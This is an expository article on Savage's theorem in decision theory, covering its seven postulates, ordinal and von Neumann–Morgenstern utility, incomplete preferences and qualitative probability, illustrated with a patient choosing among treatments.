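# Savage's theorem and utility representations of complete and incomplete preferences

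## Preferences, outcomes and what it means to represent them by a utility function

Savage's theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose among options and how they ought to. It concerns choices whose results depend on facts the agent does not know. If the agent's preferences among such options obey seven axioms, then there are a probability measure and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by the probabilities of those results. Both the probabilities and the utilities are derived from the preferences, so the agent need not start with any numbers.

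The American statistician Leonard J. Savage published the theorem in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*. In the revised edition, Savage (1972) offers the axioms chiefly as a standard by which people can check their own decisions for consistency, much as they use logic to check their beliefs. He grants that the axioms are crude predictions of behaviour. One of them requires, among other things, that the agent be able to compare any two options. Without that requirement, a single utility function no longer suffices, and later theorists used sets of functions instead.

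### States, events, outcomes and acts

Take a patient with a disease that comes in two types. Nobody yet knows which type she has, and the result of each treatment may depend on it. Six results matter:

- H: full recovery
- D: death
- A: 20 more years of life at 70% quality
- A+: 21 more years at 70% quality
- B: 15 more years at 90% quality
- M: a middling result, better than D and worse than H

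The pair A and B comes from *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020), which uses it as a case where a person may find it hard to state any clear preference.

A *state* is a full description of how the world might be, so far as it matters to the decision. Exactly one state is true. In the simplest version of the example there are two states, type 1 and type 2. An *event* is a set of states. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with; Savage's word is "consequence", and he allows it to cover money, health, the approval of friends or anything else the person cares about. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Three of the patient's treatments, written as acts, look like this:

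| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | H | D |
| Drug | A | B |
| Standard care | M | M |

Standard care is a *constant act*, since it gives the same outcome in every state. Savage starts from preferences among acts and uses constant acts to define preferences among outcomes. By his definition, the patient prefers H to M exactly when she prefers the act that gives H in every state to the act that gives M in every state, whether or not any real treatment works like that.

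The table can be refined to fit a more realistic decision. If the patient does not know whether surgery cures type 1, Savage splits that state into "type 1, and surgery works" and "type 1, and surgery fails", so "type 1" becomes an event containing two states. He also treats a sequence of decisions, such as "have the surgery, and if the disease returns, take the drug", as one act, chosen once. Taken to the extreme, this would mean choosing a plan for one's whole life at once, which Savage calls ridiculous. In practice people isolate a small problem and apply the theory to it, and he admits that he has no general rule for how to isolate one.

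### Preference, indifference and incomparability

We write x ≽ y when the agent weakly prefers x to y (finds x at least as good as y). The relation ≽ is a *preorder* if it is reflexive (x ≽ x for every x) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). It is *complete* if, for every x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).

The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. When both hold, she is *indifferent* between x and y. When neither holds, x and y are *incomparable* for her. Completeness rules out incomparability but allows indifference.

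Indifference and incomparability look alike from the outside, because in either case the patient has no strict preference between A and B. A small improvement to A can distinguish them. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B, and prefers A+, the same life as A with one more year, to A. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. B ≽ A+ cannot hold, because together with A ≽ B it would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts her preference for A+ over A. She must therefore strictly prefer A+ to B. If she still has no strict preference between A+ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B. Savage describes essentially this test, with a small bonus in place of the extra year, and notes as a weakness that whoever runs it must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person.

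Some authors do not separate indifference from incomparability. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, defines indifference as the absence of strict preference, which may arise because the person finds the options equal, is unsure, or cannot compare them. Indifference in this wide sense need not be transitive. In his example, someone who thinks $1,000 is the best size for a grant prefers $955 to $950 but has no sure preference between either amount and $1,080. The narrow definition, which counts only ties as indifference, is equivalent to Fishburn's when preferences are complete. It is more useful when they are incomplete, because it distinguishes ties from pairs of options that the person does not rank.

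Savage considered allowing such gaps, which he thought would do justice to the feeling of vacillation. He guessed that this approach would prove "a blind alley", losing much power for little gain in realism, but added that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the question.

### What "represented by a utility function" can mean

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome. People who say that such a function represents someone's preferences may be making any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

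A utility function may represent only a ranking of outcomes, meaning that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The size of the gaps between the numbers then doesn't matter. If the patient ranks H above M and M above D, the values 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

A stronger claim is that the *expected values* of the numbers reproduce a ranking of lotteries or acts. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers then matter. Suppose the patient can choose between M for certain and a fair coin toss between H and D. If H, M and D have values 3, 2 and 1, the toss has expected value 2, the same as M. If they have values 100, 2 and 1, the toss has expected value 50.5, far above M. Both assignments rank the outcomes in the same order, but only the second ranks the toss above M, so at most one of them can represent her preferences in this sense.

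The third claim involves a set of functions, with x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set assigns x at least as high a value as y. Suppose one function multiplies years by quality, giving A 14, A+ 14.7 and B 13.5. Another multiplies years by the square of quality, which gives quality more weight, and its values are 9.8 for A, 10.29 for A+ and 12.15 for B. Both functions rank A+ above A, but the first ranks B below both and the second ranks B above both. A patient whose preferences are represented by this pair of functions prefers A+ to A and finds B incomparable with either, so neither function alone represents her preferences.

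### Numbers for a complete ranking

The weakest claim can nearly always be made for a complete ranking. If the outcomes are countable (finite in number, or possible to list as a first, a second, a third and so on), then every complete and transitive ranking of them has a utility function. Fishburn's proof builds the function one outcome at a time. Tied outcomes count as a single item, and the items are listed in any order. The first item gets the value 0. The m-th item gets the value m if it is better than everything before it and −m if it is worse than everything before it. Otherwise it falls between two neighbours that already have values, and it gets any rational number between those values. Such a number always exists because there is a rational between any two different numbers.

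Suppose the patient ranks H first, then A, then M, then D, and the list runs H, D, M, A. H gets 0. D is worse than H, so it gets −2. M lies between them and can get −1. A lies between M and H and can get −½. Each new value matches the patient's ranking of the outcomes listed so far, so the finished function matches the whole ranking.

Conversely, any preferences that a single function represents in this sense must be complete and transitive, because the real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. If a patient finds A and B incomparable, no such function can represent their preferences, however few outcomes there are.

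The utility function is unique only up to strictly increasing transformations. If u represents the preferences, so does f(u) for any strictly increasing f, and any two functions that represent them are related in this way. We therefore cannot conclude from the numbers alone that H is twice as good as M, or that the step from D to M is larger than the step from M to H.

The result can fail when there are uncountably many outcomes. For example, each outcome could be a pair (x, y) of numbers between 0 and 1, where x might represent the length of the patient's life and y its quality. A *lexicographic* ranking orders these pairs as a dictionary orders words. The pair with the larger x is better, and if the x's are equal, the pair with the larger y is better. This ranking is complete and transitive but has no utility function.

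To see why, suppose that a utility function u did represent these preferences. For each number r between 0 and 1, the outcome (r, 1) is better than (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0), and we can pick a rational number q(r) strictly between them. Now take r smaller than s. Then (s, 0) is better than (r, 1), because its first coordinate is larger, so q(r) < u(r, 1) < u(s, 0) < q(s). Different values of r therefore get different rationals. But there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1 and only countably many rationals, so no such u exists.

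According to a 1954 theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it has a *countable order-dense subset*. This is a countable set Z of outcomes such that, whenever x ≻ y and neither x nor y is in Z or tied with a member of Z, some z in Z satisfies x ≻ z ≻ y. If the outcomes are countable, Z can be all of them. For the real numbers in their usual order, Z can be the rationals. The lexicographic square has no such Z, because for every r, Z would have to contain (r, 1), (r, 0) or something strictly between them. All of these have first coordinate r, so Z would need a different member for each of uncountably many values of r.

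Fishburn concedes that the condition has no simple intuitive meaning. For outcomes that are lists of quantities, he also proves that a utility function exists under conditions that are easier to judge. One exists if the ranking is complete and transitive, more of any quantity is better, and, whenever y is better than x but worse than z, some blend of x and z is worse than y and some other blend is better than y. The lexicographic patient's preferences violate only the last condition. She ranks every blend of (0, 0) and (1, 0) above (0, 1), because every blend has some positive length of life and, for her, no gain in quality makes up for any loss of length. Few people are likely to have preferences like that, so the counterexample limits the mathematics more than it limits the practical use of ordinal utility.

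### Lotteries with known probabilities

Differences in utility are meaningful only if the agent compares risky options. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with nonnegative probabilities that add up to one. Mixing two lotteries p and q in the proportion α to 1 − α gives a third lottery, αp + (1 − α)q, in which each outcome's probability is the weighted average of its probabilities in p and q.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which preferences among lotteries follow expected utility. For finitely many outcomes the conditions are these:

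- **Completeness and transitivity**, now for lotteries.
- **Continuity.** If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q, with both ingredients present each time.
- **Independence.** If p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r for every lottery r and every α above 0 and up to 1. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, she is also indifferent between the two mixtures.

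The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x), where each sum runs over all outcomes.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, sets out the theorem for a computer proof checker, but his continuity condition mistakenly covers the case where q is the same lottery as p. The agent would then have to prefer some mixture of p and the worse lottery r to p itself, which independence forbids. As a result, only an agent indifferent among all lotteries meets his conditions as written. The version above avoids this problem by using strict preferences.

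The utility function u is now unique up to a choice of zero and unit, so any other function that works has the form au + b, where a > 0. We can therefore set u(D) = 0 and u(H) = 1. If the patient is then indifferent between M for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of H and a 20% chance of D, u(M) must be 0.8.

Some economists objected that this contradicts the ordinal result, which says that any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences equally well. Savage attributes the objection to confusion over the word "utility". Applying an increasing function to the expected utilities of lotteries preserves their order, but the new value of a mixture is generally no longer the weighted average of the new values of its parts. This averaging property distinguishes the von Neumann–Morgenstern function from other utility functions that represent the same preferences.

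The description of each lottery includes its probabilities. The patient's surgery gives H if the disease is of type 1 and D if it is of type 2, but nobody has told her how probable type 1 is. The surgery is therefore not a lottery in this sense, and the theorem does not apply to her choice until someone supplies that probability.

### Before 1954

The idea of maximising expected utility is much older than these axioms. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738, partly in response to a gamble that pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ for every positive whole number n. The expected payment is infinite, yet a player who pays $128 to enter has only a 1 in 64 chance of at least breaking even, and no sensible person would pay a large fee. Bernoulli concluded that people consider what money is worth to them rather than the amount, and suggested measuring that worth by the logarithm of wealth. He gave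 no argument that people maximise its *expected* value. Economists later adopted the idea of utility without the probabilities. Vilfredo Pareto then pointed out that choices among sure outcomes determine utility only up to increasing transformations, and by Savage's account, almost all economists came to regard the probability-free notion as discredited.

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently concluded that probability is a person's degree of belief, and that bets reveal it. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates the method with a game. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and Patrick then decides which of them buys the ticket and which sells it. If John's probability for the event is 0.25, any price other than $25 exposes him to a trade he thinks unfavourable. If there are several events, his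 prices protect him from a guaranteed loss only if they obey the laws of probability. The method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to John however wealthy he is, which is reasonable only for small stakes.

According to Pawitan and Lee, Ramsey and de Finetti took utility as given and derived probability, while von Neumann and Morgenstern did the reverse. This describes de Finetti better than Ramsey, whom Savage credits with also defining utility through the behaviour of a person bound by certain postulates. Savage took his view of probability mainly from de Finetti, including the idea of finding out which of two events a person thinks more probable by letting her choose which one to stake a prize on. He described his treatment of utility for gambles as "virtually copied" from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and he thought Ramsey's essays close in spirit to the first five chapters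 of his own book. His own contribution was a system of axioms about preferences among acts, which assumes neither a money scale nor known probabilities, and a proof that both the probability measure and the utility function follow from it. Such axioms apply directly to the patient's choice between surgery, the drug and standard care.

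## Savage's seven axioms and what the theorem says

Savage introduces his axioms, which he calls postulates P1 to P7, over several chapters and repeats them on the endpapers of his book. They all concern preferences among acts. Every function from states to outcomes counts as an act, so the patient must rank many treatments that no hospital could offer.

If f and h are acts and E is an event, then fEh is the act that gives the same outcomes as f on E and as h everywhere else. Likewise, xEy gives the outcome x on E and y otherwise. If E is type 1, x is H and y is D, then xEy is the surgery. An outcome's letter on its own also stands for the constant act that always gives that outcome.

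### P1: one ranking of all acts

**P1.** The relation ≽ among acts is complete and transitive.

Under P1, the patient can compare any two acts, including surgery, the drug and standard care, and her comparisons fit into a single ranking, possibly with ties. If she finds the drug and standard care incomparable, she violates P1.

An agent who prefers one option to another only when the difference exceeds a threshold can also violate P1. *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility* (Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen 2023) gives an example. Adapted to a medical setting, the agent wants to avoid death but prefers one treatment to another only if it lowers the chance of death by more than 75 percentage points. She has no strict preference between certain death and a 50% chance of it, or between a 50% chance and none, but she does prefer no chance of death to certain death. P1 fails whether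 a lack of strict preference counts as indifference, which makes her preferences intransitive, or as incomparability, which makes them incomplete.

### P2: shared outcomes do not matter

**P2.** For all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E, fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

When two acts give the same outcomes outside E, the agent's preference between them depends only on what they give on E. In the following table, plans 1 and 2 give the same outcome if the disease is type 2, and so do plans 3 and 4. The two pairs differ only in what that shared outcome is.

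| Plan | Type 1, surgery works (20%) | Type 1, surgery fails (30%) | Type 2 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | M |
| 2 | H | D | M |
| 3 | M | M | D |
| 4 | H | D | D |

Under P2, the patient prefers plan 1 to plan 2 if and only if she prefers plan 3 to plan 4. She might violate this if she likes to know what is coming. Harju and colleagues describe an agent who calculates an expected value and then adds a bonus equal to the probability of the most likely outcome. If D, M and H are worth 0, 2 and 5, plan 1 scores 3 and plan 2 scores 2.5, so she prefers plan 1. But plan 3 scores 1.5 and plan 4 scores 1.8, so she prefers plan 4. The main dispute about P2 is whether such a taste is irrational.

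P2 lets us define preference given an event. We say that f ≽ g *given E* if fEh ≽ gEh for some act h, and P2 ensures that the choice of h makes no difference. An event is *null* if the agent is indifferent, given that event, between any two acts. For example, if the patient were certain that she did not have a third type of the disease, the event that she has it would be null for her.

On the endpapers P2 looks quite different: for any acts f and g and any event E, either f ≽ g given E or g ≽ f given E. Here "f ≽ g given E" has a more demanding definition, quoted by Pawitan and Lee, which requires that fEh ≽ gEh for every h and that gEh ≽ fEh either for every h or for none. The axiom therefore requires more than completeness, although it is worded like another completeness axiom. If P1 holds, it is equivalent to the version in the text.

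Liu (2020), in *Incomplete Preference and Indeterminate Comparative Probabilities*, defines conditional preference without the second requirement, which makes the endpaper axiom weaker than the axiom in the text. Suppose a patient judges every treatment by its worst possible outcome. If two treatments both give D for type 2, she is indifferent between getting H and M for type 1. If both give H for type 2, she strictly prefers the one that gives H for type 1. Changing the shared outcome from D to H turns her indifference into a strict preference, which violates P2 as the text states it. But changing the shared outcome never reverses a strict preference of hers, so she satisfies the endpaper version under Liu's definition.

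P2 is usually called the *sure-thing principle*. Savage used that name for a looser idea, which he illustrated with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and concludes that he should buy it. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used this idea to support P2, P3 and P7, and that he did not make it an axiom because doing so would have required further terms for knowledge and possibility.

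How close P2 is to the businessman's reasoning depends on how one formalises "would buy if he knew". Liu takes it to mean that f is at least as good as g on each part of the state space, whatever outcomes the two acts share elsewhere. The resulting principle is weaker than P2, and the worst-case patient satisfies it. Baccelli and Hartmann require only that f be at least as good as g on each part when both acts agree with one particular act h elsewhere. Because this premise is weaker, the principle is stronger, and they show that it is equivalent to P2 if P1 holds. The worst-case patient violates it because, if h gives D in every state, she is indifferent between any two treatments on each part, yet she is not indifferent between all treatments.

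### P3 and P4: separating value from belief

**P3.** If E is not null, then x ≽ y if and only if x ≽ y given E.

Under P3, the ranking of outcomes is the same whichever event occurs. If the patient prefers A (20 more years at 70% quality) to B (15 more years at 90% quality), she must also prefer A given type 1 and given type 2. She would violate P3 if type 2 caused pain that made long survival a burden, and she therefore preferred B given type 2. The natural repair is to describe the outcomes more fully, counting "A with pain" and "A without pain" as different outcomes. The axiom exempts null events because the agent is indifferent between all outcomes given such events.

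Baccelli and Hartmann show that P3, like P2, is equivalent to a dominance principle if P1 holds. The principle for P3 applies to acts f and g when the states can be divided into finitely many events on each of which both acts are constant. If f's outcome is at least as good as g's on every one of these events, then f ≽ g. If it is also strictly better on a non-null one, then f ≻ g. Savage had proved this equivalence using P2, which turns out to be unnecessary.

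**P4.** Suppose x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′. Then for all events A and B, xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.

The agent's preference between betting on event A and betting on event B does not depend on the prize. Suppose the patient prefers H for type 1 and D for type 2 to the reverse because she thinks type 1 is more probable. She should then also prefer one extra year of life for type 1 to the same extra year for type 2. Both pairs of outcomes must be strictly ranked, since a bet between tied outcomes would reveal nothing about her beliefs.

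One can satisfy P3 and still violate P4. Suppose the patient thinks the two types equally probable, and values D at 0 and H at 3 whatever her type. She values M at 1 if she has type 1 and at 2 if she has type 2. The order of D, M and H is the same for both types, as P3 requires. Now consider three bets:

- With H as the prize and D as the alternative, a bet on either type is worth 1.5.
- With M as the prize and D as the alternative, a bet on type 1 is worth 0.5 and a bet on type 2 is worth 1.
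- With H as the prize and M as the alternative, a bet on type 1 is worth 2.5 and a bet on type 2 is worth 2.

An observer who tried to infer her beliefs would conclude from the first bet that the types are equally probable, from the second that type 2 is more probable, and from the third that type 1 is more probable. The values come from an example Harju and colleagues use to show that P4 does not follow from the other axioms.

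### P5, P6 and P7: something at stake, small events and infinitely many outcomes

**P5.** There are outcomes x and y such that x ≻ y.

Only an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes violates P5. We could not infer anything about her beliefs from her preferences, because a constant utility function represents her preferences when paired with any probability measure.

**P6.** If f ≻ g and x is any outcome, then the states can be divided into finitely many events such that, for each of these events E, xEf ≻ g and f ≻ xEg.

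P6 requires that, however good or bad x is, the states can be divided into events so small that changing the outcome of either act to x on any one of them leaves the preference unchanged. Suppose the patient's probability for type 1 is 60%, and her utilities for H, M and D are 1, 0.8 and 0. Standard care then has expected utility 0.8 and surgery has 0.6. Three tosses of a fair coin, unrelated to the disease, divide the states into eight events of probability 1/8. If standard care led to death on one of these events, its expected utility would fall to 0.7. If surgery led to full recovery on one of them, its expected utility would rise to 0.65. She prefers standard care in both cases. A smaller difference in expected utility would require more tosses, and since differences can be arbitrarily small, P6 can always hold only if there are infinitely many states.

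Preferences can violate P6 however many states there are. Suppose the patient prefers H to M, but prefers M to any treatment that gives D on a non-null event, however improbable. In any division of the states into finitely many events, at least one event is non-null, and putting D on that event reverses her preference for H over M. Adding more coin tosses therefore does not remove the violation. No utility function with a finite value for death can represent her preferences, because a small enough chance of a finite loss would not outweigh the gain from M to H.

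**P7.** If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E. Likewise, if g(s) ≽ f given E for every s in E, then g ≽ f given E.

Here g(s) is the constant act that gives, in every state, the outcome that g gives in state s. If a treatment is at least as good as every outcome another treatment might lead to, it is at least as good as that other treatment. If g has finitely many outcomes, this already follows from P1, P2 and P3, because f is at least as good as the best of those outcomes.

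P7 adds a restriction when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose an outcome is a number of months of survival, with no upper limit, and the states are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The patient gives each state probability 0 and the even states together probability 1/2. To score a treatment, she takes the probability of surviving at least m months, finds its limit as m grows, and subtracts the probability of surviving only one month. Treatment g gives n months in state n. Treatment f does the same in even states but gives two months in odd ones. Treatment g scores 1 and f scores 1/2, while a treatment that gives the same number of months in every state scores at most 0. She therefore prefers f to every outcome that g could lead to, but she also prefers g to f. Savage devised an example of this sort, and Harju and colleagues adapted it to show that such preferences can satisfy all the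 axioms except P7.

### The theorem

The probabilities in the theorem are *finitely additive*, meaning that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Textbook probability theory usually also requires this for infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. The example about months violates that requirement, because each single number has probability zero but all of them together have probability one. The probabilities are also *convex-ranged*, which means that an event with probability p contains an event with probability q for every q between 0 and p.

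For simple acts, which have only finitely many outcomes, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, give a version of the theorem that amounts to the following. Preferences satisfy P1 to P6 if and only if there are a convex-ranged, finitely additive probability measure P and a non-constant utility function u such that

f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(f = x)u(x) ≥ Σ P(g = x)u(x),

where each sum runs over all outcomes and P(f = x) is the probability of the event on which f gives x.

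To cover all acts, the preferences must also satisfy P7. The sums become integrals, and u must be bounded, meaning that all utilities lie between two fixed numbers. Fishburn proved this full version in 1970. Harju and colleagues state it with a "non-atomic" measure, which usually means that every event of positive probability has a part of smaller positive probability. That condition is too weak. As Abdellaoui and Wakker note, being convex-ranged is a stronger property when probabilities are only finitely additive.

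Suppose the patient's utilities for A and B are 0.85 and 0.8, and the other numbers are as before. The drug then has expected utility 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.83, compared with 0.8 for standard care and 0.6 for surgery. In both versions of the theorem, P is unique, and u is unique up to a choice of zero and unit, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But P is unique only because the representation gives each outcome the same utility in every state. If utilities may vary with the state, other probabilities can represent the same preferences.

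### P3 follows from the other axioms

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six axioms, which nobody seems to have noticed for more than sixty years. His article misstated P5 and P6, but Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected them and noted that the proof needs neither. P3 can therefore be derived from P1, P2, P4 and P7 alone, and the derivation can be short.

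Suppose first that x ≽ y, and let E be any event. The act yEx gives only the outcomes x and y, and x is at least as good as both, so x ≽ yEx by P7. These two acts differ only on E, so x ≽ y given E. Learning that E has occurred therefore never reverses a preference between outcomes.

Conditioning on E might still turn a strict preference into a tie. Suppose x ≻ y, but the agent is indifferent between x and y given E. Then she is indifferent between getting y for certain and a bet that pays x if E occurs and y otherwise. Getting y for certain is the same as making that bet on an impossible event. By P4, the same indifference holds for every other strictly ranked pair of outcomes, so she is indifferent given E between the two outcomes in each pair. Outcomes that were tied remain tied, by the first step. So she is indifferent between all outcomes given E, and P7 extends this to all acts, which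 makes E null. Therefore, if E is not null, every strict preference between outcomes remains strict given E, and P3 follows.

The derivation uses Savage's P7. Fishburn's version looks weaker, because it implies f ≽ g only when f is *strictly* better than every outcome of g. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, shows that the two are equivalent if P1, P2 and P6 hold. P3 is therefore redundant with Fishburn's version too, though this argument also uses P6.

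Without P7, P3 is needed. An agent might calculate expected utilities as usual, except that she gives some events negative weight, and so prefers D to H if one of those events occurs. If the weights are suitably divisible and add up to one, her preferences among simple acts satisfy P1, P2, P4, P5 and P6. But she prefers an act that gives D on such an event and H otherwise to one that gives H in every state. This violates P3. It also violates P7, because H is at least as good as every outcome of the first act. Harju and colleagues suggest that P3's redundancy went unnoticed partly because courses usually cover only finitely many outcomes, where P7 is left out and P3 is needed. They also show that P3 is the only one of the seven axioms that follows from the rest.

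### Which axioms expected utility requires

Anyone who maximises expected utility with a non-constant utility function satisfies every axiom except, possibly, P6. P1 holds because expected utilities are numbers, which are completely ordered. P2 holds because outcomes that two acts share add the same amount to both expected utilities. P3 holds because having x rather than y on E changes expected utility by P(E)[u(x) − u(y)], which has the same sign as u(x) − u(y) when P(E) is positive. P4 holds because the expected utility of a bet on A minus that of a bet on B is [P(A) − P(B)][u(x) − u(y)], so when x is better than y, which bet is better depends only on the probabilities. P5 holds because u is not constant. P7 holds because if none of the values being averaged exceeds a given number, their average doesn't either.

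By contrast, someone can maximise expected utility and still violate P6. Suppose that the two types are the only states for the earlier patient, who gives type 1 a probability of 60%. She prefers standard care, with an expected utility of 0.8, to surgery, with 0.6. The states cannot be divided more finely than into the two types, and if standard care led to death for type 2, its expected utility would fall to 0.48 and she would prefer surgery.

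This matters if the axioms are norms, as Savage chiefly intended. We can ask a patient to make her preferences transitive, but it would be odd to call her irrational because her problem has only two states. Nor can we simply drop P6, because the remaining axioms do not guarantee expected utility. Suppose a patient with two states doesn't care which type goes with which outcome, so that each treatment amounts to a pair of outcomes. She ranks the pairs as follows, from worst to best:

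DD, DM, MM, DA, DH, MA, AA, MH, AH, HH

Improving either member of a pair always makes the pair better, and she satisfies every axiom except P6. If she maximised expected utility, both types would have probability 1/2. Her preference for DA over MM would then require u(D) + u(A) > 2u(M), and her preference for MH over AA would require u(M) + u(H) > 2u(A). Adding these gives u(D) + u(H) > u(M) + u(A). But she prefers MA to DH, so no utility function fits her preferences.

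A defender of Savage can answer that she should consider coin tosses too. If her ranking is extended to treatments that also depend on an unlimited series of tosses, it must violate at least one of the seven axioms, because otherwise the theorem would supply the utilities that we have just shown cannot exist. This is a good reply if she ought to have preferences about such treatments. If she can reasonably decline to form any, the axioms give her no reason to change her ranking. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) takes a related view of expected-utility analysis in general. He regards it as an argument that compares the agent's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and he thinks this comparison is convincing for some problems but not others.

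Abdellaoui and Wakker reduce the richness that the theorem needs by replacing P6 with two weaker conditions. One rules out an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive, equally likely, non-null events, and every expected-utility maximiser satisfies it. The other, *solvability*, applies when improving an outcome of f throughout some event would change f from worse than g to better than g. It requires that making the improvement on only some part of that event would make f exactly as good as g. Solvability allows some finite problems, such as one with two outcomes and n equally likely states, but it is still an assumption about how finely the states divide. They note that without any such assumption, the axioms become much more complex and may need infinite sequences of conditions.

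Savage also assumes a rich set of acts, although this assumption is not one of the seven axioms. To rank outcomes as Savage does, the agent needs a constant act for each outcome, including some acts that could not exist. Liu illustrates this with Savage's example of a cook making an omelette with a sixth egg that may be rotten. No act yields a good six-egg omelette in the state where that egg is rotten, so the constant act for that outcome is impossible. Liu reports that he and Haim Gaifman weakened the assumption to two constant acts, one better than the other, which is enough for the theorem about simple acts.

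## How the proof gets numerical probabilities from bets

Savage's proof derives probabilities first, then utilities. Axioms P1 to P5 yield a ranking of events from less likely to more likely, and P6 turns that ranking into numerical probabilities.

### Ranking events by likelihood

Suppose x ≻ y. The act xEy is then a bet on the event E that yields x if E occurs and y otherwise. The agent considers E *at least as likely as* F, written E ⪰ F, if she weakly prefers the bet on E to the bet on F with the same prizes, that is, if xEy ≽ xFy.

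P5 guarantees a strictly ranked pair of outcomes to bet with, and P4 ensures that every such pair gives the same ranking of events. The patient in the last section who valued M differently for the two types violates P4, so she has no single ranking of events.

A ranking of events is a *qualitative probability* if it has the four properties that Liu lists:

- It is complete and transitive.
- Every event is at least as likely as ∅, the impossible event, which contains no states.
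- The certain event, which contains every state, is more likely than ∅.
- If G shares no states with E or F, then E ⪰ F if and only if E ∪ G ⪰ F ∪ G, where E ∪ G is the event that E or G occurs.

The first property follows from P1. The second follows from P3, since changing y to x on an event never makes an act worse. The third follows from P5, because a bet on the certain event always gives x and a bet on ∅ always gives y.

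The fourth property follows from P2. Since G shares no states with E or F, the bets on E and F both give y on G. If we change this shared outcome to x, they become bets on E ∪ G and F ∪ G, and by P2 the agent's preference between them stays the same. So when we compare two events, we can ignore the states they share. To compare "type 1 or heads" with "type 2 or heads", the patient only needs to compare "type 1 and tails" with "type 2 and tails".

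We can also add comparisons. Suppose A ⪰ B and C ⪰ D, where A shares no states with C, and B shares none with D. Then A ∪ C ⪰ B ∪ D, and the result is strict if either comparison is. If no two of the four events overlap, A ∪ C ⪰ B ∪ C because A ⪰ B, and B ∪ C ⪰ B ∪ D because C ⪰ D, so the result follows by transitivity. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove the general case by repeatedly removing and restoring common parts.

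### A ranking that fits no probabilities

In 1949 de Finetti conjectured that, for finitely many states, properties like these guarantee a probability measure that ranks events in the same order. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. Suppose the patient's disease has five possible subtypes, which we treat as states 1 to 5, and she makes these four comparisons, where ≺ means "is less likely than":

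- {4} ≺ {1, 3}
- {2, 3} ≺ {1, 4}
- {1, 5} ≺ {3, 4}
- {1, 3, 4} ≺ {2, 5}

If a probability measure agreed with her, the four probabilities on the left would add up to less than the four on the right. But states 1, 3 and 4 appear twice on each side, and states 2 and 5 once. The two sums are therefore equal, so no probability measure agrees with her.

We still need to check that a qualitative probability can contain these comparisons. We give states 1 to 5 the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and rank the 32 events by total weight. The two events in each of the four pairs above tie, with totals of 6, 7, 11 and 12. Each of the five other ties reduces to one of these when we remove the states common to both events. For example, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3} both weigh 8, and removing state 2 leaves {4} and {1, 3}. We break the four ties as in the list, and each of the other five in the same direction as the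 tie it reduces to. No three events have the same weight, so this cannot create a cycle, and the ranking keeps all four properties. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, give general conditions under which breaking a measure's ties this way produces a ranking that no measure fits.

If H and D are the only outcomes, every act is a bet on some event, so this ranking of events determines all of the patient's preferences. Those preferences satisfy every axiom except P6. No utility function could fit the preferences of the two-state patient in the last section, but this patient's preferences fail at an earlier step because they don't yield probabilities.

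Such an example needs at least five states. Kraft and his colleagues found the extra condition that larger finite problems need, and the logician Dana Scott restated it in 1964. A qualitative probability has an agreeing measure if and only if there is no list of comparisons A₁ ⪰ B₁, A₂ ⪰ B₂ and so on, at least one of them strict, in which every state appears in as many of the A's as of the B's.

This condition can be hard to check. If a five-state ranking without ties violates it, four comparisons are always enough to show the violation, and for six states five are enough. Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 comparisons are always enough for n states. Conder and Slinko refuted this with a seven-state ranking whose conflict appears only when one combines seven different comparisons.

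Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, uses bets to explain what is wrong with violating the condition. Suppose the patient chooses one ticket from each of four pairs, where each ticket pays $1 if its event occurs. Her ranking leads her to take the tickets on {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}. If she expects these four to pay more in total than the four she rejected, she is mistaken, because both sets pay $1 in states 2 and 5 and $2 in the other states.

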